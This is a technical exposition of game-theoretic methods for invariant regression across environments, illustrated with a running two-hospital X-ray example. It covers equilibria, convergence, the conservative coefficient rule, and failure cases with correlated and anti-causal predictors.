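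An equilibrium can exist without being unique. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved uniqueness for games that are strictly concave in a sense he defined. The regression game is not one of them, because it can have several equilibria. If both hospitals have a coefficient of 2 on cloudiness, the analysts can split it as 1 and 1 or as 3 and −1, and in both cases neither analyst gains by changing their part. For prediction, it matters only whether the sum is unique.

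### Why the bound applies to each entry separately

The conservative rule handles one predictor at a time, so the game has to split into a separate game for each predictor. This is possible partly because of the assumption that every predictor whose coefficient varies between the hospitals is uncorrelated with all the others. Each such predictor then adds its own term to a hospital's error, as in the comparison with pooled regression, but the weight in that term is now the sum of the two analysts' choices.

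The shape of the bound also matters. Because the limit applies to each entry separately, an analyst can use the full range for scanner marks and still have the full range for cloudiness. Ahuja and colleagues point out that other norms do not allow this separation. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the vector, for example, using more of the range for one predictor would leave less for the others.

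Limiting the length of each analyst's coefficient vector, rather than each entry separately, can shrink the combined coefficient on a stable predictor. Suppose there are two uncorrelated predictors with variance 1. The first is stable, with a coefficient of 2 in both hospitals, and the second is spurious, with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5. If every entry must lie between −3 and 3, the equilibrium sum is 2 on the stable predictor and 0 on the spurious one, which gives the ideal predictor. If instead each vector may have a length of at most 3, the sum on the spurious predictor is still 0, but the sum on the stable predictor falls to about 1.84. The analysts set their spurious entries to about 2.86 and −2.86, so the length limit leaves each of them only about 0.92 for the stable predictor.

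### Who ends at which bound

Because the predictors are separated, we need to study only one. Let its environment coefficient be $a$ in hospital A and $b$ in hospital B. Each hospital's analyst wants the sum $s$ to be as close as possible to that hospital's coefficient, so $a$ and $b$ are the analysts' targets. Assume both targets lie between $-W$ and $W$.

An analyst whose target is above $s$ would gain by raising the sum, so at an equilibrium that analyst must already be at $W$. Likewise, an analyst whose target is below $s$ must be at $-W$. Only an analyst whose target equals $s$ can be anywhere in between. Theorem 2, the main result of Ahuja and colleagues, follows from this.

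When the signs conflict, with $a < 0 < b$, the sum $s$ must be 0. If $s$ were positive, it would be above analyst A's target, so A would be at $-W$. But analyst B can add at most $W$, so the sum could not be positive. If $s$ were negative, it would be below B's target, so B would be at $W$, and the sum could not be negative. At $s = 0$, neither analyst has reached their target, but A is at $-W$ and B is at $W$, so neither can move the sum any closer to it.

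Now suppose both targets are positive, with $0 < a < b$. If $s$ were above $a$, analyst A would choose $-W$, so the sum would be at most zero and could not be above $a$. If $s$ were below $a$, it would be below both targets, so both analysts would choose $W$ and the sum would be $2W$, which is more than $a$. So $s = a$. Analyst B wants a larger coefficient and stays at the upper limit $W$, while analyst A reaches the target $a$ by choosing $a - W$.

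| Targets | Analyst A ends at | Analyst B ends at | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a < 0 < b$ | $-W$ | $W$ | 0 |
| $0 < a < b$ | $a - W$ | $W$ | $a$ |
| $b < a < 0$ | $a + W$ | $-W$ | $a$ |
| $a = b$ | any allowed choice | $a$ minus A's choice, if allowed | $a$ |

These sums are the conservative rule. The analyst with the smaller coefficient wins because the other one runs out of room first.

The result also answers a question that Ahuja and colleagues raised in their 2020 paper. They had shown that a bounded linear game has an equilibrium, and that its ensemble is an invariant predictor if all the choices lie strictly inside the bounds. They suggested finding out when equilibria lie on the boundary instead. In the two-hospital game this happens whenever the environment coefficients differ. The sum is then usually not invariant on the raw predictors, because at least one analyst would still like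 to change it.

Theorem 2 allows the stable predictors to be correlated with each other, but its claim about every equilibrium can fail when they are. For example, two stable predictors could have true coefficients of 1 and a covariance of −1.5 in both hospitals, with variances of 4 and 1 in hospital A and 1 and 4 in hospital B. If analyst A chooses $(W, -W)$ and analyst B chooses $(-W, W)$, the sum is $(0, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. Analyst A could gain only by raising the first entry or lowering the second, and the bounds prevent both. The bounds block analyst B in the same way, so this is an equilibrium. The published proof excludes such points because neither analyst's gradient is zero, but an analyst at a bound may be unable to follow the gradient. Other equilibria have the correct sum, and the procedure described next reaches one when it starts from zero.

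### Playing the game in turns

The algorithm that Ahuja and colleagues propose for finding the equilibrium is best-response dynamics again, now with the bounds:

1. Set both coefficient vectors to zero.
2. Let analyst A choose the allowed vector that minimizes the error in hospital A, with B's vector held fixed.
3. Let analyst B do the same for hospital B, with A's new vector held fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither vector changes, and return the sum.

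Each step is a least-squares problem with bounds on the coefficients. For an uncorrelated predictor, the analyst subtracts the other environment's current choice from the target and, if the result lies outside the bounds, takes the nearer bound.

Here is the play for targets of 1 and 3 and a bound of 5.

| Turn | Who moves | A's choice | B's choice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
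| 2 | B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | A | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | B | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | A | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | B | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | A | −4 | 5 | 1 |

The first five turns look like those of the unbounded game, which cycles forever. On turn 6, analyst B would need to choose 6 to bring the sum to 3, but the bound allows only 5, so the sum reaches 2. Analyst A then chooses −4, which returns the sum to 1. Analyst B would now need 7 but can only stay at 5, so the game ends.

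Suppose analyst A's target is −1 and analyst B's is 2. A starts with −1, B answers with 3, and A goes to −4. B then needs 6 but stops at 5, which gives a sum of 1. A needs −6 but stops at −5, which gives a final sum of 0.

Theorem 3 of Ahuja and colleagues states that this procedure ends at the conservative rule, under the same assumptions as Theorem 2. On every turn after the first, until one analyst reaches a bound, each analyst moves by the difference between the two targets, one always upward and the other always downward, so one of them must reach a bound after finitely many turns. When the targets have the same sign, the analyst with the larger target in magnitude reaches a bound first. The other analyst then has enough room to set the sum to their own target and does so on the next turn. For stable predictors, analyst A sets all the coefficients correctly on the first turn, and analyst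 B leaves them unchanged.

### How long the play takes

Ahuja and colleagues also limit the number of minimizations. Let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest nonzero difference between the hospitals' coefficients on any predictor. The limit is

$$\frac{2W}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

This number is described both as the total number of turns and as the number of turns for each environment, but only the second is correct. In the play with targets 1 and 3, the formula gives $2 \times 5 / 2 = 5$, but there were seven minimizations, four by analyst A and three by analyst B. The formula's value, rounded up to a whole number, does limit how many times each analyst changes a choice.

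The smallest difference between a predictor's two coefficients determines how long the play lasts. With a bound of 5 and coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2 on scanner marks, each analyst makes 16 changes. With coefficients of 0.5 and 0.49, each makes 451, so the two solve about 900 regressions to choose between nearly identical numbers. On real data, even the stable predictors have slightly different estimated coefficients, and one of them may well prolong the play. An analyst loses little by stopping early in such a case, because the sum stays between the two coefficients throughout.

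The analysts can also approximate the rule without minimizing exactly. In a variant that Ahuja and colleagues describe, both analysts use signed gradient descent. They move at the same time, and each changes every entry by a small fixed step, up if the target is above the current sum and down if it is below. With targets of 1 and 3, both raise the sum until it passes 1. They then move in opposite directions, and the sum stays the same until analyst B reaches the bound. After that, only analyst A can move, and the sum falls back toward 1 and oscillates around it by about one step. If the targets have opposite signs, the steps cancel from the start and the sum stays at zero. A small enough step brings the result within any chosen distance of the rule.

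### How to choose the bound

Theorems 2 and 3 require the box to contain both hospitals' least-squares solutions. As long as it does, its size does not affect the final sum. Raising the bound from 5 to 50 leads to the same coefficients but takes roughly ten times as many turns. The bound therefore differs from the penalties used to shrink regression coefficients, where changing the strength of the penalty changes the answer.

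A bound that is far too small changes the answer. If $W$ is 0.8, two analysts who agree on a coefficient of 2 for cloudiness both choose 0.8, and the sum is 1.6 instead of 2. For a single uncorrelated predictor, the condition is stricter than necessary. Two analysts can reach a sum of $2W$, so $W$ only needs to be at least half the smaller coefficient in magnitude. If the coefficients have conflicting signs, any positive bound works.

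An analyst does not know the coefficients in advance. They can either choose a generous bound and accept the extra turns, or fit a regression in each hospital and set the bound above the largest coefficient. But once they have fitted those regressions, they could apply the conservative rule directly, without the game.

The two analysts must also have the same bound, symmetric around zero. Suppose the targets are −1 and 2 again, but analyst A may go only to −5 while analyst B may go up to 6. The game then ends with a sum of 1. So the preference for zero comes from the limits, not from the data. The limits are set so that two opposed analysts cancel exactly, which reflects the belief that a predictor on which the hospitals disagree should have no weight.

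### The same game as a voting rule

Economists had studied this kind of game well before 2021. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, considered voters who decide on a quantity, such as the share of a budget for public schools. Each voter names a number between fixed limits, and the outcome is a weighted average of the votes. Renault and Trannoy give the example of a training tax in France. Each company chooses which institution receives its tax, so the overall allocation is an average of the companies' choices, weighted by how much each pays.

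Voters who want a different outcome from the current one exaggerate in the direction they prefer. At equilibrium, nearly everyone votes for the lowest or highest value allowed. In one example, four voters with equal weight want 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two vote 1, the other two vote 0, and the outcome is 0.5.

Renault and Trannoy proved that the equilibrium outcome is unique. They also proved that, if the upper limit on votes is high enough, the outcome is the median of the voters' preferred values and some fixed numbers that depend on the weights. For two voters with equal weight and the full range of votes, the only such number is the midpoint of the range. In the regression game the midpoint is zero, so the outcome for one predictor is the median of $a$, $b$ and zero, which is the conservative rule.

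The convergence result also has a counterpart. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013) proved in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* that, for a family of such rules, any sequence of best responses converges to an equilibrium from any initial votes. These results concern a single quantity, so they apply to the regression game only where it splits into a separate game for each predictor. The mathematics of that case was largely known. The new parts are its application to regression coefficients and the comparison with pooled regression.

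### What the game adds to two regressions and a formula

Under the assumptions of Theorems 2 and 3, an analyst gets the same coefficients by fitting each hospital's regression once and applying the formula. This takes two minimizations, while the game takes 32 for the scanner marks, so there must be some other reason to use the game.

Ahuja and colleagues present the constrained game's combination of guarantees as its advance over competing methods. The game consists of convex minimizations, provably converges, and provably ends closer to the ideal predictor than pooled regression does, at least with confounders only and uncorrelated spurious predictors. Invariant risk minimization and its successors have no proof that they do better than pooled regression, even on data from a linear model, because they minimize a non-convex loss. A search on such a loss can end in a poor solution with no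 indication that it has. The ensemble game of 2020 had no convergence guarantee.

It is an advantage over those methods, but the formula has it too. Fitting two separate regressions is also a convex problem, needs no convergence proof, and has the same guarantee, because the guarantee applies to the final coefficients, however they are computed.

Their other argument is that the game could extend to models for which no formula exists. They suggest kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity of a new case to each case in the data. Its predictions can follow curves but are linear in the similarities, so much of the analysis might carry over. Each environment would choose a function from such a class, with a bound on the function's norm. They offer this as a starting point and prove nothing about it. The choice of norm may be a problem. In the simplest case, an ordinary linear model,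 the usual norm is the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. Bounding that length reduced the stable coefficient from 2 to 1.84 in the earlier example. With this bound, an equilibrium would still exist, but the conservative rule would no longer describe it.

The game could also be used when data cannot leave their source. Each analyst needs only the other's current coefficients, so hospitals could play it without sharing patient records. *FL Games*, by Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, develops a game-theoretic method for federated learning, in which many participants train a model together while each keeps its own data. For linear regression with two hospitals, however, the formula is again more efficient, since the hospitals would exchange coefficients once instead of on every turn.

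The game and the formula can give different answers only when the assumptions fail, especially when the spurious predictors are correlated. The constrained game still has an equilibrium in that case, because Debreu's conditions do not require the predictors to be uncorrelated, but it no longer splits into a separate game for each coefficient.

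## Correlated, anti-causal and mixed predictors

The formula for the game's equilibrium assumes that a predictor whose coefficient varies between hospitals is uncorrelated with all the others. An anti-causal predictor usually breaks this assumption. It is correlated with the stable predictors because they affect the outcome, which in turn affects it. Even a stable predictor's coefficient may then vary, as in the example from Arjovsky and colleagues.

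### An effect of the outcome among the predictors

Suppose that staff read the severity grade of an X-ray and then set the patient's oxygen dose. Let $X_1$ be cloudiness, $Y$ the grade and $X_2$ the dose, with

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \zeta$$

where $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ are independent. The ideal predictor is $(1, 0)$. The variance of $\zeta$ is 1 in both hospitals, but the variance of $\varepsilon$, written $\tau_e$, is 0.04 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B.

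The environment coefficients follow from one observation. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals $\varepsilon + \zeta$, and it holds all the information that the predictors give about $\varepsilon$. The best linear estimate of $\varepsilon$ is therefore $k_e(X_2 - X_1)$ with $k_e = \tau_e/(\tau_e + 1)$, and the best prediction of the grade is

$$X_1 + k_e(X_2 - X_1) = (1-k_e)X_1 + k_e X_2$$

This gives $k_A = 0.04/1.04 \approx 0.04$ and $k_B = 4/5 = 0.8$. With equal amounts of data from each environment, pooled regression uses the average variance, 2.02, so its coefficient is $2.02/3.02 \approx 0.67$.

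| Regression | Coefficient on cloudiness | Coefficient on oxygen dose |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A alone | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Hospital B alone | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Pooled | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Conservative rule | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Ideal predictor | 1 | 0 |

The conservative rule takes the small coefficient on cloudiness from hospital B and the small coefficient on the dose from hospital A. Each is reasonable only alongside the other coefficient from the same hospital. In hospital B, cloudiness gets little weight because the dose carries most of the information, but the rule has removed the dose. If cloudiness rises by one unit, the grade and the dose both rise by one unit on average, yet the rule's prediction rises by only 0.24.

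If cloudiness has variance 1, the rule's mean squared error is 0.62 in hospital A and 4.28 in hospital B, compared with 0.04 and 4 for the ideal predictor. So the rule does worse than the ideal predictor even in the hospitals that supplied the data. Its coefficients are still closer to $(1, 0)$ than those of pooled regression, with a squared distance of 0.64 against 0.89, so this distance can be a poor guide to how good a model is when its predictors are correlated.

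*Learning Causal Structures Using Regression Invariance* (2017) uses the same phenomenon to tell causes from effects. If the noise variances differ between two environments, the coefficient from regressing a cause on its effect generally changes, while the coefficient from regressing the effect on the cause stays the same. This test compares both directions of regression for a pair of variables, whereas the conservative rule uses only one direction, with all the predictors in the model at once. A change in one coefficient may therefore be due to another predictor.

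### Where the game ends instead

The game does not give the same answer as the formula here. Let $s = (s_1, s_2)$ be the sum of the two analysts' choices. Ahuja and colleagues give the gradient of each hospital's error with respect to its own analyst's choice, which can be written as

$$\nabla R_e = 2\Sigma_e\,(s - w_e^*)$$

where $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of the predictors. If the predictors are uncorrelated, $\Sigma_e$ is diagonal, and whether an analyst wants to raise or lower a coefficient depends on that coefficient alone. Correlations make it depend on the others as well. In the oxygen example, with $v_e$ for the variance of cloudiness, half the gradient is

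$$\tfrac12\frac{\partial R_e}{\partial s_1} = v_e(s_1+s_2-1)$$

$$\tfrac12\frac{\partial R_e}{\partial s_2} = v_e(s_1+s_2-1) + (1+\tau_e)(s_2-k_e)$$

The first line has the same sign in both hospitals, so both analysts want the coefficient on cloudiness to be $1 - s_2$, whatever $s_2$ is.

At an equilibrium, $s_1 + s_2$ must equal 1. If the sum were below 1, both analysts would want more weight on cloudiness, so both would be at the upper bound $W$ and $s_1$ would be $2W$. Since $W$ must be at least 0.96 to include both hospitals' coefficients, $s_2$ would have to be negative. But then both analysts would also want more weight on the dose, so $s_2$ would be $2W$, a contradiction. If the sum were above 1, both analysts would want less weight on cloudiness, so $s_1$ would be $-2W$ and $s_2$ would have to exceed $1 + 2W$. This is impossible because the two analysts' weights on the dose can add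 up to at most $2W$.

So $s_1 + s_2 = 1$, and the first term of the second line disappears. This leaves the game for a single predictor, with targets of 0.04 and 0.80. The equilibrium is at the smaller target, so the equilibrium sum is 0.04 on the dose and 0.96 on cloudiness. The coefficient on cloudiness recovers because the analysts readjust it while they compete over the dose.

Playing in turns, starting from zero, also leads there. The table uses a bound of 1 and a variance of 1 for cloudiness. Each pair lists cloudiness first and the dose second.

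| Turn | Who moves | A's choice | B's choice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0.96, 0.04) | (0, 0) | (0.96, 0.04) |
| 2 | B | (0.96, 0.04) | (−0.76, 0.76) | (0.20, 0.80) |
| 3 | A | (1, −0.37) | (−0.76, 0.76) | (0.24, 0.39) |
| 4 | B | (1, −0.37) | (−0.63, 1) | (0.37, 0.63) |
| 5 | A | (1, −0.67) | (−0.63, 1) | (0.37, 0.33) |
| 6 | B | (1, −0.67) | (−0.33, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| 7 | A | (1, −0.82) | (−0.33, 1) | (0.67, 0.18) |
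| 8 | B | (1, −0.82) | (−0.18, 1) | (0.82, 0.18) |

From turn 4 on, each pair of turns roughly halves the remaining distance to the equilibrium $(0.96, 0.04)$, so the play never reaches it. With uncorrelated predictors, the play stops after finitely many turns.

The formula would give the same answer if the analyst replaced the dose with the difference $X_2 - X_1$. That difference is uncorrelated with cloudiness in both hospitals, and the coefficients become $(1, 0.04)$ and $(1, 0.80)$. The rule returns $(1, 0.04)$, which is equivalent to 0.96 on cloudiness and 0.04 on the dose when written in terms of the original predictors. But an analyst who knows to use this difference already knows that the dose is an effect of the grade, and could leave the dose out.

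In this example, the game returns hospital A's own regression, which is nearly ideal because hospital A's grades have so little noise. If $\varepsilon$ had a variance of 1 in hospital A instead of 0.04, the game would end at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and pooled regression would give $(0.29, 0.71)$. The game's result would still be closer to the ideal predictor, but it would put half the weight on an effect of the outcome.

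### The published two-predictor experiment

Ahuja and colleagues ran a simulation with one stable and one anti-causal predictor and the same noise variances as above. They say they drew the strength of the outcome's effect on $X_2$ at random, but their pooled coefficients are consistent with the strength of 1 used here. They compared the game with pooled regression, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and invariant causal prediction (ICP), which tests sets of predictors for invariance.

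| Method | Coefficient on stable predictor | Coefficient on anti-causal predictor | Squared distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained game, bound 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Constrained game, bound 5 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| IRM | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Game with a penalty on squared coefficients | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Game with a penalty on the largest coefficient | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
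| Game without a bound | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Pooled regression | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| ICP | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The constrained game ended almost exactly at the calculated equilibrium. ICP accepted neither predictor, so its model gives both zero weight. It is the only method in the table that fully excludes the anti-causal predictor, but it has the largest distance because it also excludes the stable one.

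The game without a bound has no equilibrium, but it produced the same coefficients as pooled regression because Ahuja and colleagues had the analysts take small gradient steps instead of minimizing completely on each turn. The sum of the analysts' coefficients then moves by the total of the two hospitals' gradients. This is gradient descent on the hospitals' total error, so the sum settles at the pooled solution. The two gradients there are equal and opposite but not zero, so the analysts' separate coefficients keep drifting apart even though their sum no longer changes.

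This drift continues until one analyst reaches the bound, and the sum then begins to move away from the pooled solution. A mild penalty only shrinks the coefficients a little and leaves them close to the pooled ones, as the table shows. The improvement over pooled regression therefore depends on the analysts reaching the bound.

### When the strength of the effect changes

So far the hospitals differed only in the noise in the grades. They could also differ in how strongly the dose responds to the grade. Let $X_2 = \alpha_e Y + \zeta$, with a variance of 1 for $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ in both hospitals. The same reasoning as before gives the environment coefficients

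$$w_e^* = \left(\frac{1}{1+\alpha_e^2},\ \frac{\alpha_e}{1+\alpha_e^2}\right)$$

The table shows two cases with equal shares of data.

| Strength in A and B | Hospital A | Hospital B | Rule and game | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| 0.5 and 2 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.58, 0.34) |

With strengths of 1 and 2, the squared distance from the ideal predictor is 0.80 for the rule and the game but 0.52 for pooled regression. The guarantee for confounded predictors therefore cannot be extended to all anti-causal predictors without a further condition.

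The point $(0.2, 0.4)$ is an equilibrium in this case. It is hospital B's own best regression, so analyst B has no reason to move. Half of hospital A's gradient at this point is $(-0.4, -0.6)$, so analyst A wants to raise both coefficients and must already be at the upper bound on both. Analyst B chooses $0.2 - W$ and $0.4 - W$, which keeps the combined coefficients at $(0.2, 0.4)$.

In the oxygen example, both analysts wanted $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ for cloudiness. When the strengths differ, analyst A wants $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ and analyst B wants $s_1 + 2s_2 = 1$. They then also compete over the stable predictor, and the analyst who wants less weight on it can win. For one stable and one anti-causal predictor, equal strengths in the two hospitals are enough to prevent this. Both analysts then agree on the first coefficient for any given value of the second, and the game ends no farther from the ideal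 predictor than pooled regression does.

The coefficients are more misleading when the strengths are 0.5 and 2. The coefficient on the dose, the anti-causal predictor, is 0.4 in both hospitals, while the coefficient on cloudiness, the stable predictor, falls from 0.8 to 0.2. An analyst who relied on comparing coefficients across hospitals would wrongly conclude that the dose is stable and cloudiness is spurious. The dose's coefficients match exactly only by coincidence, because the two strengths must multiply to 1, but strengths near these values are nearly as misleading.

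*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* notes that more data does not help when a regression wrongly includes an anti-causal predictor. Once such a predictor is included, the analyst can no longer interpret the other coefficients one at a time.

### Predictors that mix stable and spurious quantities

The rule can also fail when the predictors are all uncorrelated, though it works in this example. Suppose that cloudiness and scanner marks are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and that their coefficients are $(1, 0.5)$ in hospital A and $(1, -0.5)$ in hospital B. The coefficients on the marks have opposite signs, so the rule gives $(1, 0)$, the ideal predictor.

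Now suppose that the image software does not report cloudiness and marks separately. It reports their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$ to keep the variance at 1:

$$Z_1 = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad Z_2 = \frac{X_1 - X_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These two columns together contain the same information as the original two and are also uncorrelated. The new axes are at 45 degrees to the old ones. The coefficients change in the same way as the predictors, so those for hospital A are $(1 + 0.5)/\sqrt2 \approx 1.061$ and $(1 - 0.5)/\sqrt2 \approx 0.354$. Hospital B has the same two coefficients in the opposite order.

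| | Coefficients on $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ | In terms of cloudiness and marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | (1.061, 0.354) | (1, 0.5) |
| Hospital B | (0.354, 1.061) | (1, −0.5) |
| Conservative rule | (0.354, 0.354) | (0.5, 0) |
| Pooled, equal shares | (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 0) |

There is no conflict of signs, so the rule keeps the smaller value of each coefficient and loses half the weight on cloudiness. Pooled regression recovers the ideal predictor exactly because the hospitals supply equal shares of the data, but it would be closer than the rule with any mixture. If hospital A supplies a share $\pi$ of the data, the pooled coefficients are $(1, \pi - 0.5)$ in the original terms. Their distance from the ideal predictor is less than 0.5 unless all the data come from one hospital, while the rule's distance is always 0.5.

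Playing the game does not help because the columns are uncorrelated, so the game gives exactly the same result as the formula. The assumption that fails is that each measured column is either stable or spurious, as in the linear model behind the guarantee. Here each column is half stable and half spurious.

A smaller amount of mixing does less damage. The table shows the rule's result for other angles between the measured columns and the original axes. Pooled regression with equal shares gives $(1, 0)$ at every angle.

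| Angle | Rule, in terms of cloudiness and marks | Distance from the ideal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 10° | (0.88, 0.16) | 0.19 |
| 20° | (0.72, 0.26) | 0.38 |
| 45° | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

Changing the units of a predictor does not affect the conservative rule's predictions. If an analyst records a length in millimeters instead of centimeters, both hospitals' coefficients shrink by a factor of ten, and so does the rule's output. But combining several quantities in one column can change the predictions. For example, a doctor can record blood pressure as two readings or as their average and difference. Least squares makes the same predictions from either version, but the conservative rule in general does not.

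Principal component analysis, an obvious remedy for correlated predictors, replaces the columns of a data set with uncorrelated combinations of them. This could satisfy the assumption of uncorrelated predictors but create the problem just described by mixing stable and spurious quantities. It also removes correlations only in the data it is applied to, so components computed from the pooled data may still be correlated within each hospital.

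The game's result depends on the choice of columns because its limit is box-shaped. If each analyst's vector instead had a maximum length of 2, the game in this example would end at about $(0.89, 0)$ in the original terms for either choice of columns. A larger maximum length would bring the result closer to $(1, 0)$. The maximin effect also does not depend on such a rotation.

Ahuja and colleagues' 2020 ensemble game avoids the problem in another way. They considered stable quantities that the analyst sees only through an invertible mixing, and argued that the ideal solution is still one of the game's equilibria if the players can choose from a very large class of functions, because that class includes the functions that undo the mixing. But they drop a term that is guaranteed to be zero only if the noise in the outcome is unrelated to all the predictors, and spurious predictors violate that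 condition. For images, where no single pixel measures cloudiness, the stable quantities would first have to come from a learned representation.

### Convergence without the uncorrelatedness assumption

An appendix to *Linear Regression Games* discusses whether players can still find an equilibrium when the varying predictors are correlated. It relies on a property called variational stability. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, define it through the direction in which each player would like to move. Let $v_e(w)$ be the gradient of player $e$'s payoff when the players' choices are $w$. The equilibria are globally stable if, for every $w$ and every equilibrium $w^\dagger$,

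$$\sum_e v_e(w)^\top (w_e - w_e^\dagger) \le 0$$

with equality only when $w$ is itself an equilibrium. Taken together, the players' gradients never point away from an equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Zhou proved that players who follow their own gradients in suitably shrinking steps then converge to equilibrium with probability 1, even if they observe the gradients with random error. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) added a guarantee for players who adjust their own step sizes. In a variationally stable game, each player's total loss compared with their best fixed choice stays below a constant, however long they play.

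The regression game has this property if the two hospitals have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Write $s$ for the current sum and $s^\dagger$ for the sum at an equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues show that the left side of the inequality then equals

$$\sum_e v_e(w^\dagger)^\top (w_e - w_e^\dagger) - (s - s^\dagger)^\top \Sigma\, (s - s^\dagger)$$

The first part cannot be positive, because no player can gain by leaving an equilibrium. The second part subtracts a squared distance.

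Covariance matrices are equal across hospitals if the hospitals differ only in how the confounders affect the outcome and in the outcome's noise. Ahuja and colleagues give this example, but it holds only if there are no anti-causal predictors, because any change in the outcome's variance also changes the variance of a predictor that the outcome influences.

### What the game computes when the covariances are equal

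Convergence to an equilibrium is useful only if the equilibrium is a good predictor. With equal covariance matrices it has a simple description. Let $c_{e,j}$ be the covariance of predictor $j$ with the outcome in hospital $e$. If the bound is wide enough, the game's sum minimizes

$$\tfrac12 R_A(s) + \tfrac12 R_B(s) + \sum_j |c_{A,j} - c_{B,j}|\,|s_j|$$

This is pooled regression with a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient, a form of the lasso. The penalty is larger for predictors whose covariance with the outcome differs more between the hospitals, and zero for those whose covariance is the same.

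To see why, note that both analysts' gradients come from one shared function,

$$-\tfrac12 s^\top\Sigma s + w_A^\top c_A + w_B^\top c_B$$

so an equilibrium is a maximum of this function. For a given sum, the best split pushes the two choices for each predictor as far apart as the bounds allow. The largest possible gap is $2W - |s_j|$, so every unit of $|s_j|$ costs some of the gap, and this cost becomes the penalty. The first term of the function also makes the best sum unique, although the analysts can sometimes split it in different ways. For a single uncorrelated predictor, the penalty moves the average of the two coefficients toward zero by half their difference, and stops at zero. That is the conservative rule again.

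The formula also keeps its advantage over pooled regression in this case, provided there are only confounders. With equal covariance matrices, each pooled coefficient is still a weighted average of the two hospitals' coefficients, so the earlier interval argument applies even if the spurious predictors are correlated. Suppose frailty affects both scanner marks and heart monitor wires with strength 1, and the noise in each has variance 1. The hospitals differ only in the effect of frailty on the grade, which is 1 in hospital A and 0.4 in hospital B. The coefficients on both predictors are then 0.33 in hospital A and 0.13 in hospital B. The formula and the game both give 0.13, while pooled regression with equal shares gives 0.23.

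### Unequal covariance matrices

Ahuja and colleagues claim that variational stability also holds when the difference $\Sigma_B - \Sigma_A$ is positive semidefinite with a smallest eigenvalue of zero. In that case, no combination of predictors has a lower variance in hospital B than in hospital A, and at least one has the same variance in both. The oxygen example meets this condition if cloudiness has the same variance in both hospitals.

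The claim is not correct, as a small example shows. Take two uncorrelated predictors with true coefficients of zero in both hospitals. The first has variance 1 in hospital A and 2 in hospital B, and the second has variance 1 in both. The difference between the covariance matrices then has eigenvalues 1 and 0. One equilibrium is for both analysts to choose zero for everything. Suppose instead that on the first predictor analyst A chooses 1 and analyst B chooses −0.9, so that the sum is 0.1. The payoff gradients are $-0.1$ for A and $-0.2$ for B, and the left side of the stability condition is

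$$(-0.1)(1) + (-0.2)(-0.9) = 0.08$$

which is positive. The error in the published proof is an inequality that replaces a matrix by its smallest eigenvalue. That step is valid when the vectors on the two sides of the matrix are the same, but here they can point in opposite directions.

Variational stability is sufficient for convergence, but play can still converge without it. In this small example, gradient steps still bring the sum to zero, and in the oxygen example the turns in the table approach the equilibrium. But the general argument covers only equal covariance matrices.

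Other unequal matrices are worse because they can rule out variational stability. The earlier example of two correlated stable predictors had one group of equilibria with the correct sum of $(1, 1)$, another equilibrium with a sum of $(0, 0)$, and no equilibrium halfway between them. Mertikopoulos and Zhou proved that a variationally stable set is always convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, so that game cannot be variationally stable. They found a similar sensitivity in a model of firms that choose how much to produce. Their test for stability always succeeds when all firms influence the price equally, but it succeeded in only 65 to 75% of cases when the influences were drawn at random.

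### Theory for anti-causal predictors

Ahuja and colleagues left the theory for anti-causal predictors to future work and relied on simulations, including some with ten predictors. The case with strengths of 1 and 2 shows that such a theory would have to assume limits on how the environments differ.

An older method does exactly that. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) allows both hidden confounders and effects of the outcome among the predictors, but assumes that the environments differ only through extra noise added to the predictors, never to the outcome. The covariance between each predictor and the unexplained part of the outcome is then the same in both environments, although it is not zero. Subtracting one environment's least-squares equations from the other's cancels this bias:

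$$(\Sigma_B - \Sigma_A)\,w = c_B - c_A$$

For example, keep $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ and $X_2 = Y + \zeta$, with a variance of 1 for $\varepsilon$ in both hospitals. Let $X_1$ and $\zeta$ have variances of 1 and 1 in hospital A, and 2 and 3 in hospital B. The equations become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix} w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the solution is $(1, 0)$, the ideal predictor. The two hospitals' own coefficients are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.75, 0.25)$. From these the conservative rule gives $(0.5, 0.25)$ and the game gives $(0.75, 0.25)$, while pooled regression gives $(0.67, 0.33)$. The two environments contained enough information to remove the anti-causal predictor completely, but it was in the covariances, and a comparison of coefficients does not use them.

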